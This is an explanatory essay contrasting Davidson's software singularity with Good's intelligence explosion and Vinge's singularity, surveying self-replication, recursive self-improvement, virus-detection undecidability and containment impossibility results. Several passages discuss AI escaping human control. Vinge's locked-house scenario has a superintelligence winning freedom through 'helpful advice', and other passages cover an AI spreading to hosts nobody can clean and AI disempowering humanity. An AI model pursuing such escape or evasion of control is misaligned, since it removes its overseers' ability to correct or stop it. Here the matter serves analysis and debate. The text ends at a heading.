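# The Software Singularity and How It Differs from the Intelligence Explosion

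## What the software singularity claims, and what the intelligence explosion argument claims

The software singularity is the claim that software could come to copy or improve itself beyond human understanding or control. It is one of several ideas about runaway technology, the best known of which is the technological singularity, a supposed future point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and ordinary forecasting stops working. Much of the thinking about that point goes back to the "intelligence explosion", which the British statistician I. J. Good proposed around 1960. He hypothesized that machines better than people at designing machines would design still better ones, leaving human intelligence far behind.

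The philosopher David Chalmers observes in *The Singularity* that people now often call the intelligence explosion itself "the singularity". Thorstad (2024), who criticizes the idea in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, takes it to be the view that artificial agents, by improving themselves, will soon surpass the average person's intelligence by orders of magnitude. IBM's *What is the technological singularity?*, written for the general public, describes AI enhancing itself so rapidly that people cannot foresee or halt the process. None of these definitions includes copying, although a program that spreads from computer to computer faster than anyone can delete it is probably the most familiar kind of out-of-control software.

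### Copying, improvement, comprehension and control

The broad claim has four parts, and each can be true without the others.

Copying, or self-replication, means that a program produces a working copy of itself, with whatever it needs to run, on the same or another machine. A machine that can run such a copy is a host. A small program may need only its own code and an ordinary computer. A large AI model also needs its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, and chips with enough memory and speed to use them. Some companies publish their models' weights. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, so the most valuable part of a copy is already public. The weights of a closed model would first have to leave the company's servers.

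The claim mainly concerns recursive self-improvement, a process in which each improved system is better at producing the next improvement. Plenty of software improves itself without doing this. For example, a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a processor, can translate its own source code into a faster compiler. If the faster compiler then translates the same source code, it produces the same compiler slightly sooner, because the gain in speed hasn't made it any better at writing compilers.

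Loss of comprehension can mean that nobody understands how a program reaches its results, or that nobody can foresee what the world will be like once such programs are at work. Good had the first sense in mind early on. In a note to *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he recalled his earlier suggestion that people would tend to credit a machine with a "judgement" when its designers and programmers did not fully understand the logic of its decision. He expected such decisions to result from reinforcement, the training of a program by reward and penalty, which programmers were already using. So a program's makers can fail to understand it long before it matches their intelligence.

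Loss of control means that no person or institution can reliably correct, limit or stop a system. People can fail to understand a system without losing control of it. Engineers cannot read a large neural network line by line as they can an ordinary program, but if it runs in one data centre, its operator can still cut the power. People can also lose control of a system they understand. Security researchers may understand every instruction in a malicious program and still fail to remove it from thousands of computers whose owners never check them.

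### Where the name comes from

The idea of a software singularity has no single founding text, and people have used the phrase and similar ones to mean quite different things.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) discusses an argument that several AI researchers, including Hans Moravec and Ray Solomonoff, had made in various forms. The argument is that hardware will keep improving until processing power beyond that of the human brain is cheap, and that somebody will then probably write the software for human-level AI within two decades. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. A "software-limited" singularity is the case in which the second step fails, so the hardware is available but the software still hasn't been written.

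In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of the talk, Sandberg (2010) gave reasons to take that case seriously. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. New algorithms depend on rare insights, and on experiments whose results researchers need before they can continue. Sandberg thought that ten thousand people working for one year probably could not beat a thousand people working for ten.

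Sandberg argued that the speed of an intelligence explosion depends on when the software arrives. If it arrives early, when the largest computers can barely run one human-level AI, there is little spare hardware, and the supply of new chips at first limits the speed of any explosion. If it arrives late, the hardware will have grown far past what one such AI needs, and its owners could immediately run many copies, or faster and larger versions. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang" and concluded that a late singularity would be sudden and hard to prepare for. The word "software" in the 2010 title thus refers to the cause of the delay. The explosion that follows uses spare hardware, and Shulman and Sandberg were not proposing that software alone could drive it.

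That proposal came with the narrower meaning that Tom Davidson gave "software singularity". His 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, was about how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. Much of the answer depends on compute, which is the hardware used to train, test and run AI systems and the processing it supplies. Davidson defined software progress as any improvement in ideas and algorithms that reduces the compute needed to train a given AI. He multiplied software by physical compute to get "effective compute". In his illustration, one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

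With this measure, Davidson could ask what would happen if AI systems did the software research while hardware stayed the same. In a passage quoted in the comments on *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, he distinguishes two outcomes. In a software singularity, each doubling of software takes less time than the one before, while in a "software fizzle" each takes longer. The outcome depends on the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, fully automated research accelerates. Davidson gave the singularity a probability of about 65 percent. His median guess was that it would improve software a hundredfold to a thousandfold before returns fell and progress slowed.

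Davidson's singularity is therefore a phase that ends. The equations go to infinity in finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity, but he did not expect actual software to do so. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* credits him with the term and describes the same two outcomes using the researcher Ajeya Cotra's names for them, "foom" and "fizzle".

A newer name for the process is the software intelligence explosion, which means accelerating AI progress driven only by AI systems improving AI software, with hardware held constant. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson argue that AI systems may not need to build better chips to drive such rapid progress, since software improvements alone could make AI far more capable on existing chips. They are responding to sceptics who often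 ask whether AI systems could build better chips fast enough.

By 2026, business writers were also using the phrase for AI tools that produce code quickly and cheaply. Maddison's *Dawn of the Software Singularity* (2026) begins with the spread of AI through nearly every industry and his own daily use of ChatGPT, Gemini, Midjourney and Claude Code at work. People can use such tools to write a lot of inexpensive software that neither copies itself nor improves its own successor, so this loose usage has little to do with either of the processes that make the singularity a concern.

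### Good's argument, step by step

Good came to the idea gradually. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) dates its first appearance to 1959, eight years after Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. By 1962 Good imagined that engineers would start with a machine whose inborn intelligence matched a small lizard's. They could then build one to match a human baby for many times the money, and one to match the baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. This would lead to an "explosive" development in science, meaning one far faster than any before. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

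The famous statement is a short passage in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Taken apart, it runs as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
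5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first step is a definition, and the second is hard to dispute. The third follows if we add a premise Good doesn't state, which is that since people built the first ultraintelligent machine, a designer better than people should be able to improve on it.

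The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which is weaker than "unquestionably" suggests. A machine that can design a better machine may design one that is only slightly better, or may take a very long time to do it. Suppose the first machine builds a successor 10 percent more able than itself, the successor manages a gain of 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on, with the gain halving each time. The machines would keep improving forever, but the total gain would stay below 22 percent. Good's premises lead to an explosion only if we also assume that the gains do not shrink in this way. Thorstad criticizes the argument at this point, saying that the hypothesis relies on growth assumptions without enough support.

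Good also considered limits. In 1962 he wrote that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons, real or artificial, might run into insuperable problems of organisation, just as businesses and countries can grow too large. He also described a world in which machine intelligence meets a ceiling and computers remain "merely fantastically useful" for looking things up, translating and writing uninspired music. He thought it more likely than not that no such ceiling exists, but he gave no argument for this estimate. The book's editor added a note that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them.

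Good's argument does not involve making copies of a machine. In 1962 he considered whether a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, and answered that people could let it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He described a future with fewer machines as they became more capable. He wanted there to be only one eventually, under the control of the United Nations, and if America and Russia each built one, he expected the two to join together.

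Readers often see the 1965 argument without its last clause, which concerns the machine's docility. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat complains that writers who quote the passage usually drop this clause, and the version in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* also omits it. Without the clause, Good's conditional claim reads as a promise. The full version leaves open whether people can control the machine, and Good expects that they will need its help to find out how. He did not oppose building one, and his paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant for many years, told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

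### Vinge and the limits of prediction

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the idea under its present name in a 1983 piece for the magazine *Omni*. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he quoted Good's passage, including the docility clause, and wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Stanislaw Ulam had already used the word "singularity" when recalling a conversation with John von Neumann about ever-accelerating technology, but Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to be the essential element.

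Vinge added to Good's argument the claim that we cannot know what follows the singularity. He described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and compared the change to the rise of humankind among the animals. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, archived by Elon University, he said he used the name because things beyond that point are completely unknowable. Good had written in 1965 that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", but only in passing, while Vinge made the unpredictability central.

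He was also less specific than Good about how it would happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, but so might large networks together with their users, people working through very close computer interfaces, or people whose intelligence had been improved through biology. He thought the first three routes depended largely on better hardware. He expected software development to be slow and full of false starts, so that human-level machines would arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain, and he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge's claim also differs from the software singularity because a singularity through networks or biology would not need a program that rewrites itself.

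Vinge was blunter than Good about control. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Some had proposed confining such machines physically and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year to think in about half a minute of the masters' time, and could surely find some "helpful advice" that would lead to freedom. Others had proposed building rules into the machine. Vinge answered that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than unrestricted machines, which competition would favour.

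The locked-house argument assumes that the prisoner wants to get out, and the competition argument assumes that no agreement between rivals would hold. Vinge defended only the second assumption, arguing that every advance in automation brings economic and military advantages too great to forgo. Both arguments concern minds far quicker or more capable than ours, so they don't apply to a simple program that escapes control by being in too many places.

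### Good's loop without new hardware

Davidson's software singularity is the intelligence explosion restricted to software. Good allowed a machine to improve its successor by any means, including better components and greater size, whereas Davidson holds the hardware fixed. Better software allows more research on the same chips, which in turn produces better software. Epoch AI models research effort as the efficiency of the AI systems times the stock of compute that runs them, so doubling efficiency doubles the research done on the same chips.

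A company can use the gain to run more copies of its AI researchers in parallel. The company starts these copies on its own machines, so no program has to copy itself onto a new host, and the company's stock of chips limits how many copies it can run.

Epoch AI points out that acceleration from software alone requires considerably stronger conditions than acceleration from software and hardware together. Research also uses compute for experiments, and better software may not greatly reduce the amount they need.

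Good's argument starts with a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything, while Davidson's can start with AI that does research about as well as human professionals, as long as there is enough of it. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson's best guess was that AI would go from the professional level to far above it in less than a year, mainly because professional-level AI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

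| Claim | What grows | What feeds the growth | Is superhuman intelligence required? | Where people would lose control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway copying | The number of copies | Hosts that the program can reach | No | On hosts that nobody can find or clean |
| Davidson's software singularity | AI ability on fixed hardware | Returns to research effort above 1 | Not at the start; AI must be able to do the research without people | When AI can do nearly all cognitive work, if it turns against people |
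| Good's intelligence explosion | Machine ability, through software or hardware | Each machine's skill at designing the next | Yes, from the first step | At the first ultraintelligent machine, if it is not docile |
| Vinge's singularity | Intelligence in machines, networks or enhanced people | Progress that superhuman minds drive | Yes, by definition | When superhuman minds arrive, since confinement and built-in rules both fail |

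Davidson's model has no variable for control, and he lists among its limits that it cannot predict whether AI will kill people if its goals are wrong. But he does say that AI able to replace all human cognitive output could very likely disempower humanity for good "if it wanted to". Fast growth in ability brings that situation sooner but doesn't determine what the AI would do in it.

### Three cases

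A computer worm is a program that spreads through a network on its own by finding vulnerable machines and running a copy of itself on each. This takes almost no intelligence. The worm doesn't improve as it spreads, so the ten-thousandth copy is no better at making worms than the first. A worm can overload a network, and its author may be unable to stop it, but its growth ends when it runs out of vulnerable machines.

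Suppose a program in a laboratory proposes changes to its own source code, tries each changed version on a set of test problems, and keeps the version with the highest score. If that version is also better at proposing changes, the improvement is recursive. Each successor differs from the program it replaces, but the system still occupies one machine, which the researchers can switch off. After enough rounds, they may no longer understand the code even though they still control the program. This is the reverse of a well-studied worm, which researchers understand but can't control.

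In a system that did both, each process could reinforce the other. Better versions might find more hosts, and more hosts would supply more compute for producing better versions. Such a system would no longer fit Davidson's definition, because its hardware would be growing along with its software, and growth in compute makes acceleration easier to achieve. But the two processes would not automatically reinforce each other. A program that has become very good at mathematics or chip design has not necessarily become good at breaking into computers. Not every host would be of much use to it, either. Thousands of scattered office machines can carry a worm, but AI research at scale needs fast chips that work closely together, and most of those are in data centres whose owners monitor what is running.

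## What theorems say about software that copies, rewrites and outgrows its readers

Before computers were common, mathematicians had worked out how a machine could copy itself and why no general method can predict what every program will do. Most of their results concern all possible programs rather than the particular ones people have to control, although the theorems are often cited as evidence that self-improving software would escape human control.

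### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

The mathematician John von Neumann outlined a theory of automata, abstract machines that follow fixed rules, in a 1948 lecture published as *The general and logical theory of automata*. According to Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he wanted to explain how organisms differ from machines. Organisms reproduce themselves and seem to grow more complex without limit, but factories are more complicated than the machines they make, so a line of machines building machines should get simpler with each generation.

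His self-reproducing automaton has four parts:

1. The constructor reads a coded description of a machine and builds that machine.
2. The copier duplicates a description without interpreting it.
3. The controller runs the constructor and then the copier, and puts the copied description into the new machine.
4. The description tells the constructor how to build another constructor, copier and controller.

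The result is a complete replica that can do the same again. Von Neumann's design uses the same description twice. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it as plain text. The description therefore doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways.

A designer can also add instructions for another machine, and the automaton will build that machine as well as copy itself. If an accident changes the added instructions, later copies inherit the change. As *From Idea to Reality* explains, such machines could therefore evolve to perform more and more complex tasks.

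Von Neumann conjectured that there is a threshold of complexity for automata, a "critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative". Above that size, automata can build others more complex and more capable than themselves, and the process can become "explosive". *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes the passage from von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks completed after von Neumann's death.

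The book supports the claim about copying with a detailed design in a grid of cells that change state according to their neighbours. The threshold remained a conjecture, and von Neumann had no exact measure of complexity with which to prove it. Even if he was right, a more complex machine isn't necessarily better at designing machines, and Good's intelligence explosion requires better designers.

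### A program that prints its own text

Software can copy itself with much less machinery. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that for any computable procedure *f* that turns programs into programs, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does. In practice, this "recursion theorem" means that programmers can write any program as if it already had its own complete text to work with. This short program in the Python language prints its own text:

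```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name *s*. In the template, `%r` is a blank for quoted text, `\n` is a line break and `%%` stands for an ordinary percent sign. The second line fills the blank with the template itself and prints the result, which is the same two lines. Like von Neumann's description, the template is used twice, once as instructions to follow and once as text to copy.

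Every general-purpose programming language allows programs that print their own source code, so choosing a different language cannot prevent self-copying. But the printed code needs a host that will run it before it becomes a working copy. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, identified three conditions that let a virus spread throughout a system: users share information, they can pass on what they receive, and their computers can treat any data as a program. A virus cannot leave an isolated system or infect one that can only display files. Cohen thought isolation was the only provably safe policy at the time, but that people who want to benefit from others' work would not accept it.

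### A machine that rewrites itself only after a proof

A program with access to its own code can also change it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with a proof searcher and an ordinary method for acting in its environment. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of its life.

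The searcher tries candidate rewrites and possible proofs. When it proves that making a rewrite now would yield more utility than leaving the code as it is, the machine makes the rewrite. The rewrite can replace all of the code, including the searcher.

If the machine left its code alone, it would keep searching and might find a better rewrite later, so it must first prove that rewriting now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that the machine never takes a small gain that rules out a larger one. This holds only relative to the axioms and the utility function. If the designers wrote the wrong utility function, the machine would make changes that provably serve the wrong goal.

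The design is also subject to a limit that the logician Kurt Gödel discovered in 1931: any consistent formal system with clearly specified axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must therefore miss some real improvements, even with unlimited time. With limited time, it must also miss those whose proofs take too long to find. Yampolskiy considers this kind of search computationally infeasible in practice. The later Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead of proofs.

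### The difficulty of trusting a successor

A further problem arises when a rewrite replaces the part of the machine that does the proving. Suppose a machine takes an action only if its formal system, T, proves that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that uses T in the same way. It would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
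2. Everything that T proves is true.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The machine cannot prove the second step. By Löb's theorem, if T proves the sentence "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P. If T proved that sentence for every P, including "0 = 1", it would prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

The machine could check each of its successor's proofs itself, but then it would have to supervise the successor forever. It could also approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, one that T can prove trustworthy. But that successor would have to choose a still weaker system for its own successor, and each generation would be able to prove less than the one before, which would undermine self-improvement.

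Löb's theorem rules out one kind of guarantee about the successor, but it does not imply that the successor would do anything unsafe. A company that is satisfied with good test results can do without that guarantee, so the theorem is an obstacle mainly to the most cautious way of building a self-improving system. Mathematicians similarly rely on arithmetic even though they cannot prove its consistency from its own axioms.

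### Yampolskiy's three levels and his limits on the last

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, separates three levels of self-change.

- **Modification** changes what a program's code looks like without making the program better. Virus writers use it to hide from detection software.
- **Improvement** tunes a program to its task but leaves the basic algorithm alone. Gains usually shrink quickly. Yampolskiy expects a compiler that optimizes itself to gain perhaps 20 percent on the first pass, 3 percent on the second and soon nothing.
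- **Recursive improvement**, or recursive self-improvement, repeatedly replaces the algorithm with a fundamentally different one.

In a companion paper, *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, he notes that each level is a subset of the one before. Buying more memory doesn't count as recursive improvement, though inventing a faster type of memory would. In 2015 he knew of no working program at the third level.

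He also collects reasons why the third level may be impossible or limited. It is often unclear whether a change is an improvement, for example if a program gets better at chess and worse at poker. Nobody knows how a system could test for intelligence above its own. Bugs too small to affect performance might accumulate over many versions until the system fails. A system's complexity might also grow faster than its ability to understand itself. These are serious practical difficulties, but they don't rule out a long run of improvements.

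One of his two more ambitious arguments is a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem but rewrites itself into one that can. The rewriting was then part of a solution that the original program produced, so the original could solve the problem after all. This shows little because it equates what a program can do now with what it could eventually do, which would also imply that a child who can't do algebra now could never learn it.

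The other argument comes from the computer scientist Matt Mahoney and concerns algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given text. Anyone can reproduce the *n*th version of a self-improving program from the first version and the number *n*, by running the first version through the rewrites. Writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, so a million rewrites would add only about 20 bits of complexity. Yampolskiy infers that such a program could gain very little knowledge.

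The mathematics is sound, but complexity in this sense is a poor measure of ability. A short program can play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, although it would need far longer than the age of the universe. A version that played perfect chess in a second would be an enormous improvement but might be hardly more complex. The bound also applies only to a program that learns nothing from outside, whereas real AI systems take in data and run experiments.

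### Why no program detects every virus

If software keeps changing, people need some way to check what each new version will do. Computer security researchers had already found limits to such checking. Cohen (1984) defined a virus as any program that spreads by inserting a copy of itself, possibly altered, into other programs. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, he gave a short proof that no program can always tell from another program's text whether that program is a virus.

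1. Suppose that somebody has written a detector, D, that is always right.
2. Write a program, CV (for "contradictory virus"), that runs D on CV's own text. The recursion theorem guarantees that this is possible.
3. If D reports that CV is a virus, CV infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and D is wrong.
4. If D reports that CV is not a virus, CV infects another program. It is therefore a virus, and D is wrong again.
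5. So no detector is always right.

Alan Turing had used the same kind of contradiction in 1936 to show that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it will stop or run forever.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly everything we might want to know about a program's behaviour. Rice's theorem says that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as whether it is under a hundred lines long, which is easy to check.

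Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, shows that a perfect virus detector would also solve the halting problem. Evans starts with any program, redirects whatever it writes to temporary copies so that it infects nothing, and adds a final instruction to infect a file. The combined program infects a file only if the original part finishes, so determining whether it is a virus would also determine whether the original program halts.

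The researchers Chess and White proved in 2000 that it can be impossible to build a perfect detector even for a virus that defenders already have. Cohen's proof did not show this, because it constructs a different virus for each detector. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) describes Chess and White's example, a virus that replaces part of its own code with a random program each time it spreads. For any proposed detector, the random part could be that detector, and the virus could then do the opposite of what the detector predicts.

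Cohen still saw some hope for defence despite these results. Any particular virus can be detected by some scheme, he pointed out, although an attacker can always write another virus that evades that scheme. If a virus always begins with the line 1234567, a computer can block it by refusing to run files that begin that way, but an attacker can get past this check by shortening the line to 123456.

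Evans describes other ways around the impossibility. A detector can be allowed occasional errors, and defenders can change a suspicious program so that it can't do harm, without first deciding whether it would. Real computers also have finite memory, so in theory their programs are decidable, but this is little help in practice because even a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

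### From "undecidable" to "uncontrollable"

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reasoning to AI. It supposes that a perfect checker can decide whether running any given program on any given input will harm people. It then constructs a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then harms people if the computation finishes. To check this program, the checker would have to solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

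This proof is about the set of all programs. To apply it to superintelligence, the researchers also assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can contain such a machine. The Max Planck Society announced the result under the headline *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

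The theorem rules out a perfect way to sort harmful actions from harmless ones. The headline goes further because the paper defines containment strictly. To count as containment, a control strategy must block the machine when there is reason to predict harm and let it act otherwise. Leaving the machine switched off would prevent all harm, but it wouldn't count because it would also block harmless actions. Blocking every action that nobody has proved safe wouldn't count either.

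Alfonseca and colleagues called containment impossible in principle in their 2016 preprint. In the more careful 2021 version, they refer to "total containment" and accept that approximate checkers might achieve an arbitrarily small error rate. Even a tiny error rate could be unacceptable if one mistake were catastrophic, but that argument is about the stakes and doesn't need computability theory.

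The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied within weeks in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), objecting that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligent machine must run arbitrary programs, since engineers could build one that doesn't. It agrees that complex AI systems may be very hard to predict in practice and considers this a great potential source of risk.

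Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They note that formal verification, which checks software by mathematical proof, works only for highly restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. In their view, a machine restricted in this way could not help with epidemics or climate change. That may be true, but no theorem supports this prediction about which programs will be useful.

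An example from Alfonseca and colleagues now supports CSER's reply. The "busy beaver" problem is to find how much a very simple abstract computer with a given number of internal states can do before it halts. They observed that the five-state case was unsettled, because about 40 machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved that they did. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues settled it in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025). They determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, showed that the longest-running one that halts takes 47,176,870 steps, and verified the proof by computer.

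So people can settle many individual cases of an undecidable problem. But this was the first new busy beaver value in over 40 years, and the record six-state machine runs for more than 10^36,534 steps. Adding a single state can make the problem vastly harder, and modern AI systems are far more complicated than either machine.

Engineers can make checking easier by planning for it from the start. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI from operations already proved to be aligned, meaning that they do what their designers intend, and requiring the AI to halt after a limited number of steps. Their 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, includes a filter that checks each output of an AI model and replaces unacceptable ones with a safe default. If the model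 always halts, the filtered system always meets the filter's standard, whatever else the model does.

The main difficulty, as they acknowledge, is defining precisely what counts as an acceptable output. A filter that checks outputs one at a time could also miss a harmful plan made up of harmless-looking steps.

When software modifies itself, a proof about one version may not apply to the next. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) treats self-modification as a procedure that turns each version of a program into its successor. If the procedure sometimes turns a safe program into an unsafe one, then under certain technical conditions Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can determine for every program whether its safety will survive the next change.

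This result also depends on leaving the system unrestricted. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem doesn't apply if developers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement. Developers could also require the system to supply a safety proof with each change. Checking a proof is quick even when finding it is hard, but the system would have to give up good changes that it couldn't prove safe.

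AI companies mostly don't build their systems in these ways. They train large neural networks and then test them, so they lack the guarantees a more restricted design could provide. Even so, an operator can switch off a program without predicting what it would do next, as long as every copy runs on machines the operator controls.

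## When self-improvement would speed up on fixed hardware

A program's self-improvement will speed up only if each gain helps enough with finding the next one. Philosophers have argued about this in general terms, and economists have turned the argument into equations that researchers can compare with data.

### Chalmers's premise and Thorstad's doubts

Good's intelligence explosion fails if each machine improves on the last by less and less. Chalmers rules this out with an added premise, the "proportionality thesis" that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designer could then design a successor at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself. After 73 such generations, the machines would be about a thousand times as intelligent as the first, assuming intelligence can be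 measured on a scale where that ratio is meaningful. At one year per generation, this would take 73 years, so the argument also requires generations to be short.

Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that Turing's design ability was only modestly greater than the average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it can't show that the thesis would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

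These objections leave the thesis without much support, but they don't show that it is false. Thorstad therefore gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate.

1. The claim is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Curves of this shape have misled people before. A famous 1960 model of world population reached infinity in 2026.
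2. Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one.
3. A single bottleneck can hold up everything else. If a program spends a tenth of its time on steps that nobody can speed up, perfecting all the others makes it at most ten times faster.
4. Growth runs into physical limits. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chip factories cost billions of dollars.
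5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the things engineers know how to increase. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather prediction. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

Diminishing returns are the most important of these, and many defenders of the singularity already build them into their models. Whether self-improvement speeds up depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to make up for them. Thorstad cites Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, so the industry needed about 18 times as much effort, or roughly four doublings, to keep up the same pace. Over the same period,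 the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the result, even though ideas were getting much harder to find. If the chips had been doing the research themselves, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, progress would have accelerated sharply.

Growth must eventually reach physical limits, but that doesn't mean it will end soon. Forethought sees no good reason to expect the limit to be just above the level of the first AI that can do AI research. Humans are presumably only the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent possible. That first AI will also probably need far more computation for its training than a human brain uses while growing up. This suggests that more efficient ways of learning exist, though it doesn't show how hard they would be to find.

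The comparison with chess ratings depends on the choice of scale. The Elo scale is logarithmic, so a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, and a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Still, defenders of the hypothesis have to choose a scale on which growth also means a greater ability to design better systems, and Thorstad is right that they have rarely done so.

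The stronger the claim, the more evidence it needs. Thorstad argues against the idea that growth will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and sets aside some weaker economic claims as contentious but worth serious consideration. Davidson's software singularity is closer to these weaker claims, since he expects it to end.

### Faster thinking and greater intelligence

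The simplest argument for a singularity is about speed. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI systems take over the research. They double their own speed after two years. Because they now work twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. Their speed becomes infinite after four years.

Hutter (2012) objects in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that a "speed explosion" is not necessarily an intelligence explosion. If a mind and everything around it speed up together, nothing changes from its own point of view. If only the mind speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation and will probably make better decisions, but there may be a limit to what it can work out from limited information. An AI researcher that thinks a thousand times faster would similarly spend much of its time waiting for experiments to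 finish.

Intelligence may also have a ceiling. Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and a formal version of this definition gives every agent a score between zero and one. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, although no computer could run it. People can easily learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and more intelligence would not help them play better. A perfect strategy also exists for chess, but it would take far too long to compute, so players can only get closer to it.

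Suppose a chess program's score, *I*, rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a year. There is no explosion on this scale, but if we measure the program's intelligence as 1/(1 − *I*) instead, it goes to infinity by the end of the year. Hutter thinks the original scale is more natural for chess, but accepts that in the real world a tiny lead on that scale might decide who survives or holds power.

Hutter also considers a society of software minds with a fixed amount of computing power, and finds an intelligence explosion there implausible even if the minds improve their algorithms. A fixed computer does limit how intelligent its software can become. But the existence of a limit doesn't establish how far below it the first AI researchers would start, and he doubts that people are anywhere near the top of the scale of intelligence.

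### Deriving the condition for acceleration

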